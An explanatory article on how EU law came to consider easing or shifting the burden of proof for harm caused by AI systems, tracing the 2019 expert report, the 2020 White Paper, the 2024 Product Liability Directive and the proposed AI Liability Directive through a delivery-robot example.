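# How the EU came to consider shifting the burden of proof for AI harm: the 2019 expert report, the 2020 White Paper and the 2020 Parliament resolution

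## Why people harmed by AI have trouble proving their case

Liability law governs who pays when one person's activity or product harms another. In the European Union most of it is national. France, Germany and Poland each have their own accident law, and the main part that the EU has harmonised is producers' liability for defective products. Between November 2019 and October 2020, three EU initiatives proposed changes to these rules for harm caused by AI systems. First, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (2019), a group of independent experts, published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (the "expert report"). In February 2020 the European Commission (2020), the EU's executive, which proposes its laws, published a White Paper on AI and a companion *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In October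 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution drafted by Axel Voss, a German member, with a complete draft regulation attached. All three concern how a court should decide a case when an AI system has injured someone and nobody can say exactly why.

### What a victim has to prove

Under fault liability, which governs ordinary accident claims, the victim must prove that she was harmed, that the defendant was at fault by acting negligently or intentionally, and that this conduct caused the harm. If she cannot prove causation, she gets nothing, even if the defendant was clearly careless. To prove fault, she must show what a careful person would have done in the defendant's place and that the defendant did less. A statute sometimes defines this duty, but often the judge has to work it out afterwards from what people generally consider prudent.

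The 1985 Product Liability Directive (Council of the European Communities, 1985, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC*) made producers liable for damage from defects in their products, even if they had not been careless. The victim must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect, given how the producer presented it, how people would foreseeably use it and when it went into circulation. The producer can then avoid liability by proving one of six defences. Two of these matter a great deal for software. One is that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation, and the other is that nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The 1985 Directive does not affect fault claims under national law, so a victim can bring both kinds of claim.

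Most countries also have strict liability, which does not depend on fault, for a short list of dangerous things such as cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. In these cases the victim has to prove only damage and causation, and causation is easier to prove. Current motor vehicle statutes require only that the car was "in operation" or involved when the accident happened.

### How sure the judge must be, and who loses if nobody knows

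The burden of proof decides which party loses if a disputed fact stays unproven, and it normally lies on the victim. The standard of proof is how sure a court must be before it treats a fact as proven, and it varies across Europe. In most civil law countries, those with codes in the French or German tradition, judges have traditionally required near certainty, or at least a high probability. In common law countries such as Ireland, a probability above 50% is enough. A victim whose account is 70% likely to be true therefore wins in Dublin but may well lose in Berlin on the same evidence. Courts in both places award full compensation if the victim meets the standard and nothing if she falls even slightly short.

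Courts and legislators have eased the victim's burden of proof in several ways. The mildest is prima facie evidence. The victim proves some links in the chain of events, and the judge infers a missing one from experience of how such events usually unfold. To defeat the inference, the defendant only has to show a genuine possibility that events took another course. The victim must then prove every link. English law has a similar rule, which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies illustrated with a case from 1863. A barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a passing pedestrian, who did not have to show what the dealer had done wrong because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses when the people inside take care.

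A rebuttable presumption goes further. The court assumes a fact is true until the other party disproves it, and casting doubt on it is no longer enough. Usually the victim must first prove something that triggers the presumption. In German medical cases, for instance, a patient who proves a grave treatment error of a kind that could worsen her condition does not have to prove that it did.

A full reversal of the burden of proof requires the defendant to disprove a fact that the victim would normally have to prove. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia do this for fault in general. Croatia does it for causation when a dangerous thing is involved, so the court treats the damage as the result of that thing unless the defendant proves otherwise. A reversal differs little from a presumption, because legislators usually reverse the burden by means of a presumption. The European Commission (2018),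 in the staff working document *Liability for emerging digital technologies*, used the two terms interchangeably for fault. Both differ more from prima facie evidence. If the judge is still unsure after hearing all the evidence, the victim loses under prima facie evidence, while the defendant loses under a reversal. Legislators tend to reverse the burden where the facts are hard to establish, so the defendant will often find them just as hard to establish.

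A French vaccine case shows how far national courts could go on their own in helping claimants prove their case. Mr J. W. was vaccinated against hepatitis B between late 1998 and mid-1999, fell ill in August 1999 and was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in November 2000. In 2006 he and his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur. Although there was no scientific consensus that the vaccine could cause the disease, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2017), in *Judgment in Case C-621/15*, held that a national court could find for the family on "serious, specific and consistent evidence". His earlier good health, the lack of any family history, the short time between vaccination and illness, and a significant number of similar reports could together be sufficient proof if they made a defect in the vaccine the most plausible explanation.

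But the judges ruled that no country could adopt a rule under which a fixed list of such facts automatically established causation, because that would undermine the burden of proof in the 1985 Product Liability Directive. National courts could be generous to victims of defective products case by case, but only the EU's legislators could reverse the burden of proof in those claims.

### What AI changes

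The 2019 expert report gives the example of a smart-home smoke detector that fails to sound the alarm. If the wiring is faulty, someone can open the device and see it. If the fault lies in the firmware, the software built into the device, the victim can still prove easily enough that no alarm went off. To show why, however, she has to pay an expert to work through the code and check whether it suits the detector's hardware. She may recover the cost if she wins, but she has to commit the money before she can estimate her chances. According to the report, this alone could stop people from suing.

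The European Commission had already described a more complicated version of the same house example. One company makes the detector, another makes the thermostat, and perhaps a third makes the application that analyses their data. The application switches the detector off for using too much power. To sue a manufacturer under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the owner would have to prove which part was not working properly.

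Self-learning makes both fault claims and product claims even harder to win. If a system has modified its own algorithm using data from its surroundings, even an expert may struggle to explain how an input led to an output. In a fault claim, there is also no settled standard for how such a system should behave, so there is no obvious way to judge whether someone was careless. A developer may have used the best knowledge available at launch, and a bad choice the system makes a year later may not result from any flaw in the original design. In a product claim, it was uncertain whether an unpredictable deviation by a learning system counted as a "defect". Even if it did, the producer could argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it.

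Software updates also make a case harder to prove, because they do not always come from the original producer. The victim has to find out whether the code was faulty from the start or became faulty later, because that determines whom she should sue. The 1985 Directive suits such cases poorly, since a producer escapes liability under it by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went into circulation. Lawyers also disagreed over whether software was a "product" under the Directive. The European Parliament (2024) settled that dispute when it adopted the text of the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software.

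The defendant usually has the best evidence. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, investigators could establish which driver-assistance functions were running because the car had recorded it. A private claimant may never see such a file, or be able to read it. Courts in medical malpractice cases have sometimes held missing records against the party that should have kept them. The experts thought judges might treat missing log files the same way, but a victim deciding whether to sue could not count on that.

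Much of this was based on prediction. The Commission's officials wrote in 2018 that they had no liability cases or court decisions to work from and had to rely on hypotheticals. The experts concluded that national law already gave victims of these technologies at least basic protection, but they were concerned that someone hurt by an AI system could receive less compensation than someone hurt in an equivalent accident involving a human or a conventional machine.

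### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

A hypothetical in the expert report is useful for comparing the proposals. A retailer, R, operates a small delivery robot that injures a pedestrian on the street. There are six possible explanations, and the evidence does not settle which is right. The experts did not assign likelihoods to them, so the percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic.

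| Possible cause | Who might answer for it | Likelihood (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| R failed to install an update that would have prevented the accident | R | 35% |
| R's employee overloaded the robot | R | 25% |
| A hacker manipulated the robot | The hacker | 15% |
| Teenagers jumped onto the robot for fun | The teenagers | 10% |
| The robot was defective from the start | The producer | 10% |
| A roof tile fell off a nearby building | The building's owner, or nobody | 5% |

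Suppose the pedestrian sues R for negligence. Her best theory is the missed update, but its 35% probability is too low even for a common law court, and overloading is less likely still, at 25%. Taken one at a time, all her theories fail everywhere in Europe. Yet the two causes that lie in R's own conduct add up to 60%, so R or its staff more likely than not caused the injury. A judge willing to add them together could find causation proven under the common law standard. Under a standard close to certainty, 60% is far too low.

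Besides proving causation, she would have to show that skipping the update was careless and that R is liable for what its employee did. In Germany, an employer can avoid this liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with due care.

A 10% probability is too low for a claim against the producer to succeed under the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The hacker and the teenagers are liable in principle, but it may not be possible to find them.

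Some legal systems have special rules for cases with several possible wrongdoers. The majority view in Europe is that all of them are jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any one. This helps her at the expense of people who may have done nothing to cause the harm, and it fits poorly when the cause may have been a roof tile. A more modern approach, used only in some systems and only in some cases, is proportional liability. Each possible wrongdoer pays according to the likelihood that it caused the harm, so R would owe 60% of the victim's loss and the producer 10%.

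A person hurt by a delivery robot on the pavement could have a harder case than one hurt by a delivery drone. The European Commission reasoned that an autonomous delivery drone is arguably an aircraft, and in most countries the operator of an aircraft is strictly liable. The victim would have to prove that the drone hurt her, but not what made it fall. No comparable rule covered pavement robots across Europe. Some countries have broad strict liability for dangerous activities, or for things in a person's keeping, that might cover the robot. In others, the victim would have to claim negligence.

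### From Parliament's robotics resolution to the expert group

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament (2017) adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution based on a committee report by its member Mady Delvaux. Members pointed out that people can claim under the 1985 Product Liability Directive only if they prove damage, defect and causation, and doubted that the Directive would be enough for robots that learn. They wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" recording what the machine did and the logic behind it, and investigators to have access to source code after an accident. They also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which proved highly controversial. Their main request was for a directive, which the Commission could refuse to propose only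 if it gave reasons, as EU Reporter explained in *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

In March 2018 the Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in two halves, one for the 1985 Product Liability Directive and one, the New Technologies Formation, for liability law more broadly. The staff working document of 25 April left open the main question of whether the burden of proof should stay with the claimant or shift to the defendant. The New Technologies Formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019, studying cases that ranged from autonomous cars and drones to healthcare applications. In November 2019 it concluded that victims should, as a general rule, still have to prove causation, with exceptions.

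## The expert report of November 2019: when the burden of proof should shift

The 16 members of the New Technologies Formation were mostly academic lawyers from across Europe. The Commission asked them whether existing liability rules were still good enough to encourage investment in new technologies and earn users' trust. They could recommend changes to national or EU law, but only to the rules on liability outside contract, which apply when, for example, a stranger's robot hits a pedestrian. Safety regulation and technical standards were outside their mandate.

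The EU's Publications Office carries the report of the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, but a disclaimer at the front attributes the views to the authors alone. Dirk Staudenmayer, a head of unit in the Commission's justice department, told Parliament's legal affairs committee on 9 January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's position and that the Commission did not yet have one. This account of the meeting comes from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, by the digital security trade association Eurosmart.

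### The general rule and its exceptions

Finding 25 of the report's 34 numbered findings keeps the ordinary rule that victims should have to prove what caused their harm. The experts kept it because they thought it fair to both sides that a person who demands compensation should normally have to prove the grounds for it. The two-page summary leaves out this finding but mentions a reversal of the burden of proof for missing logs and "facilitation of proof" where a technology makes proof unreasonably hard. Someone who reads only the summary could therefore mistake the report for a proposal that AI companies should have to disprove every claim against them.

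They then proposed six ways to help victims in particular situations.

| Finding | What triggers it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Logs are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them | The court presumes whatever the logs would have proved, until the defendant disproves it |
| 24 | Someone broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The defendant must disprove causation, fault or the defect, or several of these |
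| 15 | The technology caused the harm, and proving a defect is disproportionately difficult or costly | The producer must disprove the defect |
| 27 | The technology caused the harm, and proving fault is disproportionately difficult or costly | The defendant must disprove fault |
| 26 | A balance of six factors favours the victim | The court may ease the burden of proving causation |
| 29 | Part of a jointly supplied system caused the harm, but nobody knows which part | All the suppliers who may be responsible are liable for the full amount |

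Findings 15 and 27 help only a victim who has already proved that the technology caused her harm. Neither finding helps a pedestrian who cannot show that a robot, rather than a falling roof tile, hurt her.

A pedestrian who can show that the robot hurt her might still have to prove how safe people could expect such a robot to be, or how quickly a careful retailer installs updates. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies thought the producer or operator could often prove such facts much more easily, and that this imbalance justified reversing the burden of proof. Courts could often reach similar results with existing procedural tools, but the experts wanted a clear rule on fault to make outcomes more predictable across Europe. They did not define how much difficulty or cost is disproportionate.

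### Logging by design

Digital technology can make accidents harder to explain, but it can also record them in great detail. The experts therefore proposed logging by design, which would require producers to build systems that record what they do. This duty would apply only where such records are typically essential to find out whether a risk of the technology led to the harm.

Logging would also have to be proportionate. Lawmakers or courts would weigh its technical feasibility and cost, other ways of getting the information, the type and size of the risk, and any harm that logging might do to other people's rights. The logs would have to comply with data protection and trade secrets law. Nobody with an interest in the case should be able to tamper with them, and the victim, or an insurer who has paid her, should be able to see them.

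Autonomous cars pass this test easily. Road accidents are frequent and often severe, and a recorder adds relatively little to the price of a car. The data can also show what investigators could hardly reconstruct otherwise, such as which of two cars failed to respond to the other's signal. In her slides, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Nathalie Devillier, a member of the group, gave the example of tests of autonomous cars with access to the data recorded in the five minutes before an incident.

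An AI-equipped doll fails the test. It might manipulate a child by repeatedly mentioning certain brands, but documenting this would require recording the child's conversations, and the experts thought the loss of privacy would outweigh any benefit. A stranger might also hack into the doll, but the remedy for that is better security.

Finding 22 applies when someone breaches a duty to log or disclose data. The experts imagined a crash between A's and B's autonomous cars in which B is hurt. Normally the cars would have exchanged signals to settle which should enter the lane first. B sues, and A refuses to hand over her car's data. The court then presumes that A's car told B's car to go first but went ahead anyway. A can still escape liability by proving that this did not happen.

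The summary calls this a reversal of the burden of proof, while finding 22 calls it a rebuttable presumption. Whichever term is used, A loses if she cannot disprove the presumed fact.

If A's car never recorded the data in the first place, A has nothing to hand over and may have to pay for that reason alone. Finding 23 would let her recover the money from the producer who left out the logging function. This matters because the duty to install logging falls on the producer, while the first person to suffer from its absence may be an owner who had no say in the design. (The EU's AI Act later required high-risk systems to be capable of keeping logs.)

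### Broken safety rules

Finding 24 covers safety rules, including those on cybersecurity. In the experts' example, a hacker gets into someone's home Wi-Fi in a way typical of badly secured household devices. The victim can show that her internet-connected kettle did not meet a new security rule designed to prevent such attacks. The kettle's producer would then have to prove that the hacker got in through a different device. The finding applies only to rules adopted by lawmakers, not to technical standards that develop in practice.

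The experts also considered the opposite rule, under which a company that complied with the safety rules would be presumed not to have been at fault or not to have caused the harm. They rejected it because it would do nothing for victims who struggle to prove their case, and because these technologies change too fast for such a rule. Providers have to watch the market and respond to new threats more quickly than any rulemaker can. A company that could rely on existing rules in court would have less reason to fix newly discovered weaknesses that those rules didn't cover.

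If the operator complied with the rules, the burden of proof therefore stays with the victim, as it normally would. According to Eurosmart, Staudenmayer told Parliament's committee that an operator that breaks cybersecurity rules by failing to update its software may have to prove that it was not at fault, but that the victim has to prove her claim if the operator followed the rules.

### Causation and the delivery robot

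The experts were most cautious about causation. They declined to recommend a particular method of easing the burden, because this could interfere with national rules of procedure. Finding 26 instead lists six things for courts and lawmakers to weigh:

- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm;
- how likely it is that the cause was either the technology or something else within the same party's sphere;
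- the risk from a known defect, even if its role in the accident is unclear;
- how well anyone can trace and understand afterwards what the technology did;
- how accessible and comprehensible its data are;
- how serious the harm was, and how serious it could have been.

The second factor matters most for the pedestrian hit by retailer R's delivery robot. In the invented percentages used earlier, the two causes within R's sphere (the missed update and the overloading) account for 60%, and everything else for 40%.

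The experts described the test for such cases in two slightly different ways. In their general explanation, if one party's possible causes together pass a threshold, for example 50%, this "may also contribute" to making that party produce evidence. In the robot example, if R's causes "significantly" exceed all the others, R must prove that none of them led to the accident. A total of 60% would pass the 50% threshold, but a judge would have to decide whether it is significantly more than the remaining 40%.

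If the judge thinks it is, R has to disprove both the missed update and the overloading. R will fail because the evidence does not settle what happened, so the pedestrian establishes causation in Berlin as well as in Dublin. But if overloading were 15 percentage points less likely and hacking 15 points more likely, R's share would fall to 45% and she would probably have to prove causation herself. Real courts will not have percentages like these, so a lot would depend on the judge's impression.

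She also has to prove R's fault, but Finding 27 might shift that burden, so that R would have to prove it was not careless about the update. Finding 24 would shift the burden if skipping the update broke a safety rule meant to prevent such accidents.

Now suppose the robot kept no record of its software version, its load or the commands it received. The experts did not apply their proportionality test to delivery robots, but a duty to log seems likely, because these robots can injure people in the street and a version number or a weight reading is easy to store and reveals little about anyone. Under such a duty, the court would presume whatever she could have proved with the missing log, for instance that the outdated software made the robot hit her. She would not need any percentages, and R would have to rebut the presumption without a log. R could pass the loss on to the producer if the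 producer had left out the logging function, but not if R had wiped the robot's memory.

The presumption covers only what a log could have shown. A log might show that the update arrived three weeks before the accident and that R ignored it, but not whether a careful retailer would have installed it by then. Finding 15 also preserves the presumption for claims about defects, so the pedestrian might use the same missing log against the producer. Finding 22 does not cover what a court should do when two presumptions point to different causes.

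### Systems with several suppliers

Finding 29 covers victims who know which system failed but not which part of it. The experts imagined a burglary in a smart home where the alarm does not alert the police. A made the alarm, B made the smart home system, C installed it and D runs the software platform. A, B and D have contracts on how their products work together and how they market them. If the owner can rule out C and any outside cause, she can sue A, B and D together and collect the full amount from any of them. Each can still try to prove that their joint system was not to blame.

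The experts called such a group a "commercial and technological unit". A court would identify one by looking at joint marketing, how much the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. The internet provider would normally fall outside the unit, because a smart home works with any connection. In the past, one identifiable manufacturer would have made the whole alarm. The experts feared that, without this rule, companies might split a product into artificially separate parts to obscure who was responsible.

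The rule would do little to help the pedestrian, because the hacker, the teenagers and the owner of the roof have no business arrangement with R.

### Strict liability for operators

Her best route would be findings 9 to 11, under which some operators would be liable without fault. The experts considered this appropriate for technology that operates in non-private spaces and may typically cause significant harm, and they named delivery robots as candidates. The operator is the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology. If there is both a frontend operator, who decides on the technology's use, and a backend operator, who continuously defines its features and supports it, the one with more control over the risk is liable. That would probably be R, unless another company ran the robot remotely. The pedestrian would have to prove that the robot's operation injured her, but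 not whether the reason was a missed update, a heavy load or a defect.

### Bertolini and Episcopo's criticism

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), two private law scholars in Pisa, thought the experts had relied too heavily on rules of evidence. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, they argued that triggers such as "disproportionate difficulties or costs" were too vague for courts to apply consistently. The experts also had not said whether the EU or each country should write the rules on proving causation, so countries could adopt very different versions. This might cause the legal fragmentation that the experts wanted to avoid.

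Bertolini and Episcopo also doubted that logs would help much. A company can avoid the presumption in finding 22 by handing over the data, and the victim then needs an engineer to find and interpret the relevant part. People with small claims would give up. Proving a breach of a safety rule can be just as expensive. In their view, a company that breaks a mandatory safety rule should simply be liable.

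The experts had anticipated part of the objection about logs. They wanted companies to disclose data in a readable format, and one of the six factors in finding 26 is whether the data are comprehensible. A company that delivered encrypted files might therefore not avoid a shift in the burden of proof. But even a readable log may take an expert to explain, and none of the 34 findings would require the defendant to pay for one, so the criticism seems right for small claims.

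Bertolini and Episcopo preferred to change the substance of liability. They suggested that the claimant might not have to prove the defect or causation, and that the producer or operator could then contest the presumption. This would also shift the burden of proof, so their disagreement with the experts is largely about when the shift happens. The experts would let a judge decide after the accident, based on how hard the case is to prove. Their critics wanted lawmakers to decide beforehand, for one class of technology at a time, as lawmakers had done for drones and driverless cars.

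The experts also proposed substantive changes. Besides strict liability for operators, they wanted producers to be liable for defects that arise after a sale if they still control the updates, and to lose the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) notes that members of the group later used a European Law Institute response to a public consultation to repeat their view that producers' strict liability should play a central role.

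The other main criticism concerned the line between high and low risk. The experts had not defined how severe or how frequent harm must be before strict liability applies, and Bertolini and Episcopo called the test circular. For new technologies, the data needed to measure the risk often do not exist, so an operator might learn only in court which kind of liability it faced. The experts' examples also focused on heavy objects moving through public places, but a smart-home application can burn down a house and kill the guests inside, and trading or diagnostic software can also cause severe harm.

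The experts singled out public places because a passer-by may have neither a claim under a contract, as a patient injured by a surgical robot usually does, nor a compensation scheme, as a factory worker does. The critics accepted that other sources of compensation matter, but their example of the guests shows that whether a place is public or private is not a very good guide to whether the victim has one.

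Uncertainty for operators is easier to fix, because lawmakers can list the technologies subject to strict liability. The experts had said that legislators should ideally specify which operator is liable in which circumstances. Bertolini and Episcopo replied that a complete list would make the general definition superfluous. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but not of a stricter regime for the listed technologies.

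They were also concerned that the proposal would add defendants. After a driverless car crash, a victim might face a producer, a backend operator, an owner and a driver, and might end up suing the owner because the owner is the weakest opponent. The experts answered that strict liability would channel the first claim to one operator, who could then recover money from the others. This works well if the law names that operator in advance, but less well if the victim has to work out who had more control. By 2025 the AI Act had defined a category of high-risk systems, and *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommended strict liability for such systems, with a single responsible operator.

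## The White Paper of February 2020 and the laws the Commission then proposed

The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020, three months after the expert report. The paper is mostly about investment and safety requirements for high-risk AI. Its one aim on liability is that people harmed with the involvement of AI should have the same level of protection as people harmed by other technologies, while innovation continues. The Commission did not commit itself to a rule for achieving this. It promised to assess all options, including changes to the 1985 Product Liability Directive and more harmonisation of national law, and asked for views on whether to adapt the burden of proof.

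The Commission wanted people harmed by a robot to be as well protected as people harmed in other ways, but it did not promise that they would always be compensated. A pedestrian hit by a bicycle courier who rides off may also get nothing. If the courier stops, though, she can usually say what the courier did wrong. She often can't when a robot hits her, and the Commission wanted to remove that difference.

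### The companion report's questions

The companion report was more specific. In it, the European Commission asked whether the EU should ease or reverse the burden of proof in national law for damage caused by the operation of AI. It cited the experts' idea that an operator who breaks a safety or cybersecurity rule should bear the burden of proof on fault and causation. For the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the Commission said only that there might be reasons to make proof easier for victims.

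It also asked whether operators of AI with a "specific risk profile" should be strictly liable, and whether they should have to buy insurance. This group would mainly be machines that move through public spaces and can seriously hurt passers-by, such as driverless cars, drones and package delivery robots. For all other AI, which would be the majority, the Commission was considering changing the burden of proving causation and fault. It singled out cases in which the potentially liable party had not logged the relevant data or refused to share them.

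The model for strict liability with insurance was the law on car accidents. After an accident, the victim typically has a strict liability claim against the owner, a fault claim against the driver and, if the car was defective, a product claim against the producer. In practice she goes to the owner's insurer and does not have to find out why the car crashed. The insurer pays her even if the owner has no money, and can then recover the payment from the producer.

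The White Paper's "high-risk" category is separate from AI with a "specific risk profile". AI would be high-risk, and subject to safety requirements, if both its sector and its particular use involved significant risks. Hospital appointment software would not meet both conditions, despite being used in healthcare. Recruitment software would always count as high-risk because it can affect people's rights, even though it can't physically injure anyone. A delivery robot might belong to both categories, but being in one would not automatically put it in the other.

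### Records of how a system was built

The White Paper also contains a record-keeping requirement, which is different from the experts' logging by design. Developers of high-risk AI would have to keep records of how they programmed and trained a system, which data they used and how they selected it. In some cases they would also have to keep the data itself. They would make these records available on request, particularly to the authorities.

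The logs the experts proposed would instead show what the system did on the day of the accident. Training records might help the pedestrian hit by retailer R's robot prove that the producer never trained it to recognise people in poor light, but not that R skipped an update. The White Paper also would not have given her a right to see those records.

### Two consultations

The European Commission's consultation on the White Paper ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and received more than 1,250 responses, according to Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*. Of the respondents, 60.7% wanted to revise the 1985 Product Liability Directive to cover risks from certain AI applications, and 47% wanted to adapt national liability rules for all AI applications. Neither figure measures support for shifting the burden of proof, and people who answer such surveys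 are not a representative sample.

A later consultation, which closed in January 2022, did ask about proof. The law firm website mhc.ie (2022) summarised the results. Among citizens, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations, 95% said that difficulty proving defects and causation made it hard to claim for damage from technically complex products. Of all respondents except individual members of the public, 75% supported easing the burden of proof for such products by making producers disclose technical information and letting courts infer a defect or causation in some circumstances.

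Companies were less keen. They split evenly on disclosure, and most disliked the idea of letting courts draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose, citing their intellectual property. Still, about two-thirds agreed that it is hard to link damage by highly autonomous AI to a human action. Three-quarters expected extra costs if each country wrote its own AI liability rules, so business had a reason to want EU rules, though not the ones consumer groups were asking for.

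### The 2024 Product Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives, one on producers' liability for defective products and one on fault claims under national law. Only the first became law, as the 2024 Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*).

Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. The legislators thought this was fair because producers are already liable without fault, as they explained in the recitals that precede the articles. But they accepted that claimants often know far less than the producer about how a product works.

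Article 9 therefore requires the court to make the defendant disclose the relevant evidence it holds, once she has sued and presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. The court can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. That power partly answers Bertolini and Episcopo's objection that victims cannot afford to interpret logs. But she has to sue first, so she must still spend money before she knows how strong her case is.

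Article 10 then adds five rebuttable presumptions, most of which resemble something in the expert report.

| Article | What triggers it | What the court presumes | Closest expert finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose evidence under Article 9 | A defect | 22, on missing or withheld logs |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect | 24, on broken safety rules |
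| 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect | None |
| 10(3) | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation | 26, which counts a known defect in the victim's favour |
| 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causation is likely | A defect, causation or both | 15 and 26, on disproportionate difficulty and on causation |

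Article 10 matches the expert report's findings only loosely in places. Under Article 10(2)(a), the court presumes a defect regardless of what the withheld evidence concerned, rather than presuming the particular fact that a missing log would have proved. Unlike finding 24, Article 10(2)(b) does not extend to causation or fault, but it covers products that lack a legally required logging function, as recital 46 makes clear. The example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, similar to the old English case of the falling flour barrel.

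Article 10(4) matters most for AI. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove the difficulty or explain how the AI system works. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a kind of complexity courts should consider. She must also show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, which the experts had not asked for in finding 15.

The legislators did not define "likely", but they contrasted it with the high degree of probability that national courts often require, so it should help claimants in Germany. It may do little for claimants in Ireland, where a probability above 50% was already enough, unless courts read "likely" as a lower standard than that.

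According to recital 48, this approach eases proof while "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". That is true at the start of a case, because the claimant has to establish something before any presumption applies. Once a presumption applies, however, it has the same effect as a reversal.

The Directive also bars a producer from arguing that a defect arose after the product went on sale if the defect comes from software, or a lack of safety updates, within the producer's control. The experts had asked for this. They had also wanted to abolish the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but the Directive keeps it unless a country opts out. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) found in an August 2026 update that nine countries had kept this defence in laws or bills, while Finland's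 bill left it out.

### When and where the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December 2026", but the 1985 Directive continued to cover only products from before that date, so neither directive covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

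Robots already in use on the pavement generally stay under the 1985 rules. A robot may be an exception if a software update or its own continuous learning changes it substantially, because the legislators wanted to treat such a product as newly put on the market when it changes.

Each country must write the Directive into its own law by 9 December. By August 2026 only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and Freeman and colleagues counted eight more with published bills. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) told German readers to expect the new rules for apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had not sent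 a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not bind private companies directly, so without a new law Austrian courts would have to keep using the old statute and interpret it in line with the new Directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

National versions also differ on proof. Denmark's bill lets courts order a defendant to compile existing information into new documents. Finland's limits such orders to how a party presents existing evidence. That limit seems hard to reconcile with recital 42, under which evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create. Finland's bill also rules out fines for disobeying the orders. Denmark would also make distributors liable unless they show that they were not negligent, which is a true reversal of the burden of proof.

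### The delivery robot under the 2024 Directive

Suppose R's robot went on the market after the new rules took effect, and the pedestrian sues its producer. Under our invented percentages, the chance that the robot was defective from the start is only 10%. That is not "likely" on any ordinary reading, so Article 10(4) does not help her.

If the claimant can make her claim plausible, the producer has to hand over relevant test results, design documents and update records. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. She would still need to show causation. Article 10(3) of the Directive presumes causation where a defect has been "established", but it is somewhat unclear whether a presumed defect is enough.

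Her position improves a lot if the producer never supplied the missing update. The assumption so far has been that it did and that R failed to install it, in which case Recital 51 protects the producer. Without that protection, the 35% moves from R to the producer, whose share rises to 45%. Another 15% is added if the hacker would also have needed a security hole that the producer should have closed, because a producer remains fully liable when a third party contributes to the damage. At 60%, a court could well find a defect and causation likely.

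If the update was available and R ignored it, her most promising claim is against R, and that claim stays under national law. The new Directive applies to producers, importers and others in the supply chain, not to a business that merely uses a product. R would count as a producer only in special cases, for instance if it had the robot made for it or put its own brand on it in a way that presented R as the maker. Otherwise she still has to prove that R was careless and that this caused her injury. She also cannot use Article 9 to get R's maintenance records when she sues the producer, because the article covers only evidence held by the defendant.

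### The proposed AI Liability Directive

The Commission's other proposal of September 2022, COM(2022) 496, covered claims like the one against R. It would have kept national fault liability rules and added two kinds of help for victims.

Under Article 3, a court could order a provider or user of a high-risk AI system, as defined in the AI Act, to disclose evidence about the system if the victim made her claim plausible. Someone who had not yet sued could also apply if she had first asked for the evidence and been refused. She could then see the evidence before deciding whether to sue, which was an advantage over the 2024 Product Liability Directive. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

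Article 4 concerned the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did or failed to do. The court would presume this link if three conditions held:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care directly intended to prevent the damage, and the victim had proved this or the court had presumed it under Article 3;
- it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output;
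- the victim had proved that the output, or the lack of one, led to the damage.

For high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act would count, such as a provider's failure to meet the requirements on training data or a user's failure to follow the instructions. The presumption would not apply if the defendant showed that the victim could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For other AI systems, it would apply only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption in every case.

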